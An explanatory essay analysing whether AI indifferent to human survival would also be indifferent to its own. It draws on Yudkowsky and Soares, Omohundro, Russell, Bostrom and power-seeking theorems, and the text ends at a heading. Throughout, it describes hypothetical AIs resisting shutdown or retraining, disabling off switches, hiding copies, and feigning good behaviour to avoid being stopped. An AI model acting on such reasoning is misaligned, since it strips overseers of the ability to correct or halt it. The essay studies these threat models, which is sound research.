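# Would an AI indifferent to human survival also be indifferent to its own, and what would that mean for human extinction?

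## The argument and the objection to it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have long disagreed about whether building a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would end in human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it would. They claim that engineers using anything like present methods cannot control what goals a superintelligence ends up with, and that it would pursue ones in which people have no part.

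Critics object that a training process too imprecise to make an AI care about humanity may also be too imprecise to make it care about itself. An AI that does not care whether it keeps running seems unlikely to fight humanity to survive. Some critics add that it might prefer an inactive or withdrawn state that harms nobody.

Both sides talk of what an AI "wants", which here means only that the system reliably steers towards a result. The word implies nothing about feeling. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares apply the word to Stockfish, a chess program that defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They worry about future machines, not the chatbots on sale when their book came out.

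### From training to alien goals

The first half of the argument is that a superintelligence built the way engineers make AI systems would not care about us.

1. Training does not fix an AI's final goals, the things it values for their own sake. Engineers lay out billions of numbers in a repetitive structure and run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts them over trillions of words of text. Nobody can read the finished numbers, called weights, and find out what the system aims at.
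2. The goals that come out are strange. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, yet it produced a species that craves ice cream. Transformer's *Book Review* picks out a neighbouring example from the book: someone who designed natural selection would hardly have expected its products to invent sweeteners without calories.
3. Few of the goals that could come out include human welfare.
4. So the AI is indifferent to us.

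The list depends on the assumption that training produces goals. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this assumption with the example of a robotaxi, retold in *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes. A taxi that has learned a fixed sequence of turns from city hall to the airport works in only one city. To work anywhere, it needs a model of the streets and a way to use that model to reach its destination. They say this general competence brings something like wanting to arrive. Companies also have commercial reasons to strengthen this tendency, because an agent that pursues an aim on its own is more useful than one that waits for each instruction.

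They are very confident about the third step. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, they base much of their case on two claims: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. Their argument does not require the AI to be malicious. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

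Kraus doubts the comparison with evolution because AI companies can pause training, test the systems produced so far and change the procedure, which nobody could do with natural selection. This matters to both sides of the dispute because, if engineers can steer training better than the comparison implies, they may be able to instil some regard for people, and also to instil or leave out a system's regard for itself.

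### The same steps, applied to the AI itself

The objection borrows the opening of the argument and changes its subject.

1. Training does not fix an AI's final goals.
2. The goals that come out are strange.
3. Few of the goals that could come out include the AI's own existence.
4. So the AI is indifferent to its own existence, and there is no reason to expect it to fight for survival.

A difference between animals and software supports the third step. Animals that did not avoid death left fewer descendants, so a drive to live is old and nearly universal among animals. A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued that evolution honed both intelligence and the survival instinct, but that one can exist without the other, since plenty of animals have the instinct and little intelligence. A laboratory that builds intelligence would therefore not necessarily produce a survival instinct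 too. A reader of another newsletter, Human Progress, argued that self-preservation does not need evolution, because the common ancestor of all living cells already preserved itself. That argument is weak, because this ancestor was itself the product of a long evolution.

Several reviewers of the book raised the same objection. A blogger who writes as cipher puts it most plainly, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI able to outsmart people will want to stay on, when it might not care whether someone turned it off. The blogger calls this unstated assumption a major flaw but was still persuaded of the book's main thesis, because companies are deliberately building agents that act with a purpose and make choices on people's behalf. Calling the assumption unstated is too harsh if one counts the online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares state that a superintelligence would want to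 survive even without an innate survival instinct, and give a reason.

The reviewer for Changing Lanes makes a more fundamental objection, that a system without real wants would not care about being shut down. A navigation program finds a way round a closed road, and a chess program defends its queen, because each is designed to produce that output from that input. The reviewer says that calling one "wanting" and the other "computing" explains nothing. This objection proves more than most critics need, because if the system has no goals, it has no misaligned goals either, and the argument fails before it reaches the question of survival. The reviewer has since softened this view in a note about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which models graded transcripts after being told that a bad grade would bring punishment on the transcript's author. The models gave good grades about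 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when they were told that a good grade would bring the punishment. The reviewer interprets this as something close to a goal, though not yet a goal.

A sceptic can consistently say that a language model never cares about anything and only follows brittle local habits, even when it answers a question correctly. But the reader of Human Progress saw no middle position in which a model cares about finishing a task yet shows no caring when it blocks a shutdown to finish that task.

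A third review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* in The Argument, finds a different gap. It says the book barely defends the premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals, such as one that answers questions very well and honestly and has no aim beyond the answer. This premise matters because a system with no goals beyond its current answer would have little reason to preserve itself.

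The number of goals an AI has also matters. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares about a hundred, ten thousand or ten million strange things. Suppose, for illustration, that each goal independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of concerning the AI's own existence. The chance that at least one of *n* goals does so is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for a hundred goals and over 99.9% for ten thousand. So even if few possible goals concern the AI itself, an AI with many goals may still have one that does.

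The same calculation works for goals that concern people, which is a problem for the claim that an AI would not care about us even slightly. Such goals need not be good for people, though. Treating the two cases differently requires a reason why training would favour one sort of goal over the other. Yudkowsky and Soares hint at one when they say that an AI resembling today's language models would plausibly have many preferences about its own internal workings, and that satisfying them would take bigger computers.

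### An AI that wants rest

Some critics go beyond "it would not care" and suggest that a superintelligence would seek a quiescent state, in which it has no remaining aim that would make it act on the outside world. Readers discussed this idea in response to an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge. One imagined that middling levels of intelligence might want to end the world while higher ones want only "to sleep and be still", and compared the state to enlightenment. Another objected that this kind of rest requires feeling, since without feeling there is no inner peace to reach; someone conceded in reply that the premise might be false. A third asked how intelligence neutralises its own goals.

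That last demand is the hardest to meet because of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A chemist's skill, for example, doesn't determine whether she devotes her life to perfumes or explosives. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper in defence of the thesis, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" with formalising it. The paper argues against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would be well. But the thesis counts equally against the hope that a smart enough AI would realise that striving is futile. Anyone who expects intelligence alone to make an AI stop striving has to reject the thesis or find an exception to it.

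The weaker claim that an AI might turn out inactive by chance still stands. If training can produce almost any goal, some of the goals it produces may require little or no action. The orthogonality thesis allows this outcome but doesn't establish how likely it is, because the thesis is only about what is possible.

The other harmless ending that people propose is that the AI leaves Earth. In the *Transcript* of a question session on the podcast Bankless, a host relays a listener's question to Yudkowsky, asking why an AI could not blast off from Earth, go somewhere more interesting and leave us alone. The question is common enough that Yudkowsky and Soares address it in their fifth chapter. In The Algorithmic Bridge, a reader wondered how an AI that wanted eternal rest would regard a planet of noisy, nosy humans who could disturb it, and somebody answered that they would go far away and never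 come back. But going far away is a large engineering project, and the AI would not be at rest while carrying it out.

### Two kinds of indifference

The objection's fourth step combines two claims, and the link between them is the weakest part of the step. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps with a final goal. If someone drives across the country to see her sister, the visit is a final goal and filling the tank on the way is an instrumental one. "Indifferent" can therefore mean that an agent doesn't pursue something as a final goal, or that it doesn't pursue it as an instrumental goal.

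Final indifference means not valuing a thing for its own sake, though one may still value it as a means. Before a flight, for example, a traveller values her boarding pass only because she needs it to board. Full indifference means not valuing a thing either for its own sake or as a means, which is how she regards the pass once she is home.

The objection's first three steps support, at most, final indifference, meaning that the AI doesn't value its survival for its own sake. But the conclusion that there is "no reason to expect it to fight" requires full indifference, meaning that the AI doesn't value survival as a means to its other goals either. The original argument has a matching gap, since an AI with no final concern for people might still keep them because they are useful. Yudkowsky and Soares try to close that gap by arguing that people are almost never the most efficient means to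 a goal. To preserve the parallel, a critic would have to show that an AI is likewise of no use to its own goals, which looks much harder.

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, turns the objection into a design proposal: engineers should aim for a system that puts no value on its own continuation. Mao's definition compares two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is operating. U measures how much the agent values a state, and G measures how far the state achieves the agent's terminal goal, another name for a final goal. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

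U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

Being in operation has no value to the agent beyond what it contributes to the goal. Suppose the goal is to prove theorems. If the agent expects a hundred more theorems with itself running and forty without, the difference of sixty is its reason to stay on. If a replacement would prove the same hundred, the difference is zero and the agent has no such reason. Mao accepts that an agent may correctly judge that its own operation serves the goal best and act accordingly, and that an agent with an equal substitute is close to indifferent about continuing.

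The formula must also specify that G excludes the agent's own existence. Otherwise, an agent whose terminal goal was its own existence would satisfy the formula, because U and G would rise and fall together. Even with this addition, the formula captures only final indifference. Mao also claims that a system of this kind would have no instrumental basis for deception or resistance. That claim rests on a separate device, the Truncated Self-Reference Constraint, which bars the system from treating its own existence as something its plans can vary. The theorem-prover example shows why Mao needs this constraint. Without it, an agent that places no final value on its own existence would still have a reason to prevent someone from switching it off, because staying on would let it prove sixty more theorems.

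### What survival means for software

"Its own existence" hides a further ambiguity. When an animal dies, its body, its memories and its pursuits usually stop together. For a program, at least three things can come apart:

- Process survival: this particular computation, now under way on some machine, continues. It ends when someone closes the program, even if the file stays on the disk.
- Copy survival: the same weights run somewhere, on any machine.
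- Goal survival: something or other goes on pursuing the AI's goals, whether or not it shares any code with the original.

Yudkowsky and Soares's scenarios depend mostly on the last two. They expect a superintelligence to hide a copy of itself from its makers, so that the copy keeps running if they shut down the original. They also expect it to design better versions of itself, as far as it can make them keep its preferences. In these scenarios the AI treats its current process, and eventually its current weights, as expendable, much as a charity's founder is content to retire once a trusted successor runs the charity in the same way.

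An AI could therefore be indifferent to its process ending and still protect its goals. Retraining, for example, can replace what a system pursues while leaving it in service, on the same machines and under the same name. For an AI that values only the achievement of its goals, that may be a worse loss than a shutdown that leaves a successor with the same goals at work. A critic who says that an AI might not mind being turned off is most naturally read as talking about the process, but the extinction argument requires only that the AI protect its goals.

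### The questions to test

Yudkowsky and Soares say that final indifference to itself does not lead an AI to full indifference, because an AI that stops running will probably leave its goals unachieved. Their argument applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals, just as drivers bound for different cities all stop for fuel. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the objection's conclusion can be false even if its first three steps are true.

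An AI may have little or no reason to preserve itself if its goals are soon complete or if its goal is to be inactive. Such goals are possible, but whether many of the systems that training could produce would have them, or almost none, depends on what training favours.

An AI's will to survive may be neither necessary for human extinction nor enough to cause it. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI wholly indifferent to humanity would harvest the living world if it held more energy than extracting it would use, and that an AI able to harvest the sun could harvest the biosphere too. That reasoning doesn't depend on the AI wanting to survive. Robert Fisher of the University of Edinburgh, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, holds that self-preservation in a properly engineered AI need not endanger humans. The forum essay *what would power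 seeking misaligned agi actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AI would be more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to wipe them out.

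## Why an AI that does not value itself might still protect itself

The argument that unfinished goals give an AI a reason to keep running long predates *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its early versions include qualifications that are important to the dispute over indifference.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. He introduced the same example in a conference talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), by recalling a remark by Ron Arkin, who had spoken on the ethics of military robots. Arkin had suggested that some listeners might be wishing for a talk about chess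 machines, and Omohundro told them that even chess robots could do harm.

The robot in this story values only chess, so it compares possible futures by the chess in them. It wins no games in a future where someone has unplugged it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement on Omohundro's website, describes this reasoning in terms of expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A machine that maximises expected utility will form the subgoal of staying plugged in. If it believes the engineer will keep trying to unplug it, it will also form the subgoal of permanently stopping the engineer, because a utility function that counts only chess gives murder no negative weight.

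Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a conditional: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none once it is off, it should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while people at his lectures had stood up red in the face to object. The conditional is right, but it applies only if switching the robot off would stop the chess, and the chess might well go on without that particular robot.

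Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016) that a machine's wish to preserve itself follows from having a purpose, since a dead machine cannot achieve one. The wish is neither innate nor something people put there. A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee would therefore have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. One of Russell's lecture slides gives the robot's reasoning in three lines: it must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable the switch.

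This answers critics who point out that software has no evolved fear of death, because neither robot needs that fear to protect itself. But the argument has several unstated premises, including that the robot faces a real chance of being switched off before the coffee arrives and that it understands what that would mean. Alignment Forum's *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, a short entry on Russell's slogan, says that the agent needs enough awareness of the bigger picture to see that the coffee won't arrive if it stops operating. A thermostat has a target temperature but no such awareness, so it does nothing to protect its power supply.

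### What Bostrom claimed

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its standard form, a more careful one than the version on Russell's slide. It starts with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". In many scenarios, such an agent could make its goal more likely to be achieved by still being around later, which gives it an instrumental reason to survive.

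Bostrom then considers the agent the critics have in mind, an AI that engineers might design to place no final value on its own survival. He writes that such agents would still, "under a fairly wide range of conditions, care instrumentally to some degree" about surviving. This claim allows for conditions in which the agent doesn't care, and for agents that care very little. His general thesis has similar limits. He introduces it by describing goals that "almost any intelligent agent" would pursue, but the formal statement covers only "a wide range" of final goals and situations, and its prediction is limited to "many" agents.

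Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", which Omohundro used for any tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not hold back. Most people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. On Bostrom's account, an AI would likewise protect itself for instrumental reasons rather than from an urge, and it would stop once those reasons no longer applied.

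He gives a biological example of something useful losing its usefulness, though it concerns intelligence, not survival. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

For software in particular, Bostrom ranks survival below the preservation of goals. A program that can switch bodies or make exact duplicates may have little reason to preserve any particular implementation of itself. It has a stronger reason to ensure that its future versions keep its present goals, because an agent is unlikely to pursue a goal it no longer has. This supports the earlier point that an AI indifferent to its process ending might still resist retraining.

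### The break-even point

These versions of the argument rest on four conditions, apart from the agent's understanding of its situation:

- The goal is unfinished.
- The agent's continued running would help to achieve it.
- Nothing else would do the job as well.
- Protecting itself costs the agent less than it gains.

A simple model shows how the conditions interact. Suppose an agent values finishing its goal at V and will finish it if it stays on. If it does nothing to protect itself, people shut it down with probability p, and a successor then achieves a share s of the goal, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Preventing the shutdown always works but lowers the agent's payoff by c, measured in the same units as V.

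If the agent accepts the risk, its expected result is

(1 − p)V + psV.

If it prevents the shutdown, its result is V − c. Prevention is better when V − c is larger than the first expression, which simplifies to

c < pV(1 − s).

The right-hand side is the expected loss from shutdown, which is the probability of shutdown multiplied by the value of what would go undone. The agent resists only if it would lose less than that by resisting.

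| Situation | V | p | s | c | pV(1 − s) | Does it resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successor | 100 | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 30 | Yes |
| Almost equal successor | 100 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.6 | No |
| Shutdown unlikely | 100 | 0.04 | 0 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Almost equal successor, cheap resistance | 100 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Goal already finished | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | No |

The agent puts no value on its own existence in any of these rows, yet it resists shutdown in two of them. With V = 100, p = 0.3 and c = 5, it resists if its successor would achieve less than about 83% of the goal, and otherwise lets the shutdown happen.

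Russell has defended a much stronger claim. The forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes him from a debate with Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher. Russell imagines a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. The only reward is for fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. He says the agent will necessarily press the button, however small that chance is, and calls this a simple mathematical observation. He is correct for the model he describes. He mentions no loss from pressing the button and nobody else who could bring the coffee, so c = 0 and s = 0, and the inequality becomes 0 < pV, which is true for any p above zero. If pressing the button loses the agent 5% of the value of the coffee, it won't press the button when the chance of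 shutdown is below 5%.

Greater ability gives an AI more reason to resist. A superintelligence might need very little effort to resist, because it could find defences that people had not thought of, and its attempts would be more likely to work. If an attempt succeeds only with probability q, the right-hand side becomes qpV(1 − s), so a clumsy system with q = 0.1 would not resist even in the first row of the table, where its expected gain falls from 30 to 3. A failed attempt may also provoke a harsher response, which gives a weak system even less reason to resist.

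Whether an AI has reason to protect itself depends just as much on what would replace it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* states the usual assumption that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. This is often false for an ordinary task, as with the earlier theorem-prover, whose replacement might prove just as many theorems. But if training gives each system strange goals that nobody chose, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, the next model from the same company will probably have different goals, and s will be close to zero. The uncontrolled training that might leave an AI without any final concern for itself would then also remove one of its best reasons to accept replacement. The AI could raise s by copying itself in advance, but people who want to get rid of it are unlikely to see that as indifference to survival.

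An agent that has finished its goal has no reason to resist shutdown, but it may not be certain that it has finished. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. If it maximises expected utility, it could make them, count them, and then keep testing whether they meet the specification, with each test adding slightly less certainty than the last. He adds that this holds only if the agent has nothing better to do and using the extra resources has no drawback it cares about. In the model, a one-in-a-thousand doubt about a goal worth 100 leaves 0.1 at stake. With a 30% chance of shutdown and no successor, the agent would give up at most 0.03 to stay on, so even a modest drawback would be enough to make it stop resisting. A goal of keeping something in place, such as guarding the 32 paperclips forever, never finishes, so the agent keeps a reason to resist.

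The model also assumes that the agent distinguishes means from ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a flawed reward could blur that distinction. Suppose people want a system to shut itself down, but it is also rewarded for each step that helps bring shutdown about. It could earn the most reward by staying on indefinitely and repeating those steps. It would then value its continued operation even though its designers wanted it to shut down.

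### One goal among many

Everything so far treats the agent's goals as a single quantity. According to the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, this is where the informal argument needs premises that its defenders have not supplied. He reconstructs it in three steps:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving the goal by preserving itself.
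2. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent with that goal is likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent with that goal is likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects to the move from the first step to the second. An agent may have many final goals, and what helps one may damage another. A doctor who wants to publish more papers would get further by cancelling her clinics, but nobody would predict that she will if she also cares about her patients. Thorstad says the second step requires showing that survival serves the agent's whole set of goals. That requires assumptions about what those goals are, how much each one weighs, and how the agent settles conflicts between them.

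The break-even formula can account for this if c includes the damage that resistance does to the agent's other goals. In the first row of the table, the agent stands to lose 30 by accepting the risk and 5 by resisting. Suppose it also cares about doing what its operators ask. If it counts defying them as a further loss of 40, resisting would lose it 45 in total, so it complies. If it counts defying them as a loss of only 10, the total is 15, so it resists. Survival helps with the main task equally in both cases, so we can't use that fact alone to predict whether the agent will resist.

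His second objection is that the conclusion is too weak for its purpose. To support a fear of extinction, the argument has to cover situations where the agent's own actions would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Such a catastrophe would badly set back many final goals, and an agent with those goals would have reason to let people stop it. One could avoid this problem by assuming that the agent gives human welfare and preferences no final value, or that its other goals often outweigh them. Thorstad calls these strong premises that don't follow from the claim that survival is useful.

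Thorstad is right that these conclusions don't follow from the usefulness of survival, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't try to derive them that way. They argue separately, from their account of training, that a superintelligence would not care about people. If that argument succeeds, the AI would lack the goals that Thorstad offers as counterweights. The objection from indifference accepts the same account of training and applies it to the AI's concern for itself, so anyone who makes that objection can't also rely on the AI to respect human wishes. Critics who reject the account can still use Thorstad's reply. An AI with thousands of alien goals might still have some that conflict with staying on, but continuing to run would help with most of its unfinished goals at once.

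Thorstad also separates what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. When his dog picks up something on a walk, he wants to eat it, but he drops it when Thorstad tells him to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running and yet prefer to stop on request. The request may also carry information, since people who urgently want a machine turned off may have seen a disaster coming. Russell's proposed remedy relies on this information. He would give a machine the sole purpose of realising human values and leave it uncertain what those are, so that it benefits when a person switches it off to prevent a mistake.

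A machine that cared only about chess would not care if it learned that it was about to harm people. It might still let its overseers interrupt it if it expected them to catch errors in its chess. But it would accept their oversight only to serve its own goal, and would become less willing to do so as it came to trust its own judgement over theirs.

### An incentive and its strength

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defends the classic argument and discusses its limits at length. In its model, people's power to modify or stop an AI causes an expected loss to the AI's goal of d = vL, where v is the probability that people use this power and L is the average loss when they do. These correspond to p and V(1 − s) in the simpler model. If d is positive, anything that lowers v helps the goal, whatever the goal is.

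Clark attaches three conditions to "whatever". The goal must need the agent to keep running for some time, which excludes goals that it can delegate or achieve by starting a process that then runs by itself. The goal must not be human welfare itself. And the agent must treat the goal as settled, by which Clark means that it expects no benefit from human intervention, either as information about its goal or as correction of its mistakes. Clark admits that these conditions make the claim nearly true by definition, because the risk of being stopped is bad for any goal that needs the agent running.

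The more important concession is that the incentive to prevent shutdown may be weak. Clark writes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." Hardware failures and rival agents also threaten almost any long-term goal, and the threat from human intervention might be tiny by comparison. Clark says that for a well-behaved AI that people have little reason to stop, the incentive still exists but is negligible. If p in the first row of the table drops from 0.3 to 0.01, the agent would gain 1 by preventing shutdown but give up 5 to do it.

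This reassurance applies only to AIs that people rightly trust. A misaligned AI could also lower p by appearing well behaved, and that may be the easiest way for it to protect itself. Clark writes that an agent might respond to human control by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing the people in charge, or removing them. The argument doesn't show which it will choose, because that depends on what the agent would have to give up for each. Bostrom similarly says that one can predict that an agent will pursue survival as a means, but not which actions it will take. The murderous chess robot is therefore only one possible outcome of Omohundro's reasoning, and it follows only if violence is the agent's best available option.

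Some agents have no incentive to protect themselves. Clark names satisficers, which stop once a result is good enough and so may never consider the risk of shutdown, and agents that don't plan far enough ahead for a later shutdown to matter. If an agent can do nothing about a loss, Clark calls that loss a regret rather than an incentive.

Clark tested whether current AI models can work out the argument for themselves. He gave eight models from different developers only the abstract premises, including a settled goal and a standing human power to override it, and asked what followed. In 76 of 79 answers, the model concluded that possible intervention lowers the expected achievement of the goal. Only 60 answers clearly stated the further conclusion that the agent has reason to reduce the chance or the impact of intervention. In an earlier, smaller pilot, three of the eight models did not take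 that last step because the wording put the override outside the agent's control, so the agent could be hindered by it without having a reason to act against it.

The test is weak evidence of what any of these models would do, as Clark acknowledges. A single AI model scored the answers, each tested model answered at most ten times, and the premises already contained most of the conclusion. But the result makes it hard to rely on an advanced AI failing to notice that shutdown would interfere with its goals.

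### Where this leaves the objection

The critics' fourth step, from "the AI doesn't value itself" to "there is no reason to expect it to fight", is therefore invalid. Final indifference does not imply full indifference, as the first row of the table shows. A critic who wants to conclude that AIs will be fully indifferent has to argue for that separately, by giving a reason to expect short or finished tasks, equally good successors, defences that take a lot of resources, or other goals that outweigh survival.

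The inference to self-preservation also needs an argument. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that continued operation can become useful to a system that doesn't value it for its own sake, but they say this depends on the system and its constraints. Continued operation would clearly be useful to a superintelligence that had vast unfinished goals, could defend itself easily and had no successor that shared its aims, whereas it would not be to an assistant with ten minutes of work left that another copy could finish. Researchers have used theorems about randomly chosen goals to try to establish how common cases like the superintelligence's are, but for real systems that also depends on which goals training tends to produce.

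## Mathematical results on how often arbitrary goals favour survival

Claiming that most goals give an AI a reason to survive requires a way to count goals. The usual method is to list the possible outcomes, give each one a random value, and work out how often an agent with those values would do better by staying switched on. The values are random because we don't know what the AI wants. They need not include any value for its own survival, so the method can test the disputed case of an AI that doesn't value survival as an end in itself.

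### A small decision tree

Suppose an agent can either switch off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose later among k other outcomes. Each of the k + 1 outcomes gets a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties.

The agent should stay on if the most valuable outcome is one of the k. Every outcome is equally likely to be the most valuable, so the probability that staying on is better is

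k/(k + 1).

This is 90% for k = 9 and 99% for k = 99.

The advantage comes from being able to choose. Suppose instead that an agent that stays on gets one of the nine outcomes at random, with equal probability. Staying on is then better only if the average value of the nine outcomes exceeds the value of switching off. If the values come from a symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve, this happens only 50% of the time.

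When an agent can't choose which outcome follows from staying on, lopsided goals can favour either staying on or switching off. In an example with ten outcomes, switching off leads to one, and staying on leads to one of the other nine with equal probability. If the agent wants exactly one outcome and is indifferent among the rest, 90% of such goals favour staying on, because in nine cases out of ten only staying on can produce the wanted outcome. If the agent wants to avoid exactly one outcome and finds the other nine equally acceptable, 90% of such goals favour switching off, because in nine cases out of ten only staying on risks the unwanted outcome.

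An agent may also have choices to make before it switches off, such as which successor to hand its work to or whether to leave a machine running. If these choices give it m ways to switch off, staying on is better with probability k/(k + m).

| Outcomes to choose from if it stays on (k) | Outcomes to choose from if it switches off (m) | Share of goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
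| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 9 | 91 | 9% |

These percentages don't account for any value the agent loses by resisting shutdown. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of nine outcomes is worth 0.9 on average, and switching off is worth 0.5 on average. If resisting shutdown lowers the value of staying on by 0.3, the share of goals that favour staying on falls from 90% to about 60%. If it lowers the value by 0.5, the share falls to about 40%.

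### Counting by permutation

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this kind of count to Markov decision processes, the type of model Russell used for his coffee robot. They assume a finite number of states and an agent that always acts optimally for its reward function, which gives each state a number. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave.

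"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there. The definition excludes the reward for the current state and rescales the total so that it doesn't grow without limit. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only keep collecting the same reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two terminal states has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random draws.

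The results define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function, reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many reassignments make each action better. This avoids having to choose one probability distribution over reward functions. In the small tree, the rewards 1 to 10 can be arranged among the ten outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, and in 90% of them the reward of 10 belongs to an outcome of staying on. Any ten different numbers would give the same result.

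Turner and colleagues prove that if one action leaves the agent with a copy of the options another action would leave, and perhaps more, at least as many arrangements of rewards favour the first action as the second. This holds for every discount factor, but it needs symmetries that they admit are hard to satisfy. A further theorem covers more environments but applies only to an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run (γ = 1). If such an agent can choose between a larger and a smaller set of places to remain, most arrangements favour the larger set. Shutdown is only one such place, so most arrangements favour avoiding it when there are several others.

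One example is the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a "game over" state forever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. For most ways of rewarding those situations, the player should avoid the ghost. An agent that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) has no such tendency if each action leads to a single next state, because it then compares one random reward with another.

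"Most" can be weaker than it sounds, because the count leaves out ties. Suppose the earlier agent, which dreads one outcome out of ten, can choose its outcome if it stays on. In one arrangement out of ten, switching off leads to the dreaded outcome, so staying on is better. In the other nine, the agent can get an acceptable outcome either way. Staying on is therefore better in one arrangement and worse in none, so the result counts as favouring survival even though the agent is indifferent in nine cases out of ten.

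Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks usually hide some information from the agent, and that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally. They also accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some arrangements of rewards may be much more likely than others. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, and they conjecture, without proof, that patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

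### A model of resources

An earlier model, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), divides a universe into regions. At each step the agent spends resources on actions in the regions, and some actions return more resources than they use. The agent values the final state of each region separately and picks the strategy with the highest total value. The model doesn't use random goals, and it assumes that the agent can work out what every strategy would achieve.

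Extra resources only widen the agent's options, so they never make its best strategy worse. Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region and can extract resources there without any lasting loss. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could by extracting none, every optimal strategy extracts some. The same is true if the agent cares about the region, but less than it cares about what it would gain elsewhere.

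A universe made of bits illustrates this. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. It can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, and use a unit to change a 0 into a 1. If the agent gives a region no weight, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one, provided the other regions contain enough 0s to use the energy. If it gives the region some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 and burns the rest or turns them into 1s.

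This result is stronger than a majority vote because it covers every optimal strategy, but it applies only to agents whose goals meet the conditions. It also concerns resources more than survival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can model self-preservation only crudely, for example by stipulating that the agent loses all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states. Survival would then matter to the agent because it keeps options open, as in the tree. The modelling is crude because their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, whereas a real AI runs on computers in one of the regions. If the AI were indifferent to that region, then by the same reasoning it would protect the computers while they were useful and dismantle them once their parts were worth more elsewhere.

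Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers these theorems plausible but not very informative. To illustrate why they are plausible, he says that he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He objects that the model doesn't show that designers would give the region where people live a low weight, and that with a high weight, the agent would move resources into it. This is a fair objection to using the model as a forecast, but a high weight wouldn't be enough to protect people. In the universe of bits, it makes the agent fill the region with 1s, whatever the residents would prefer.

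### Gallow's random desires

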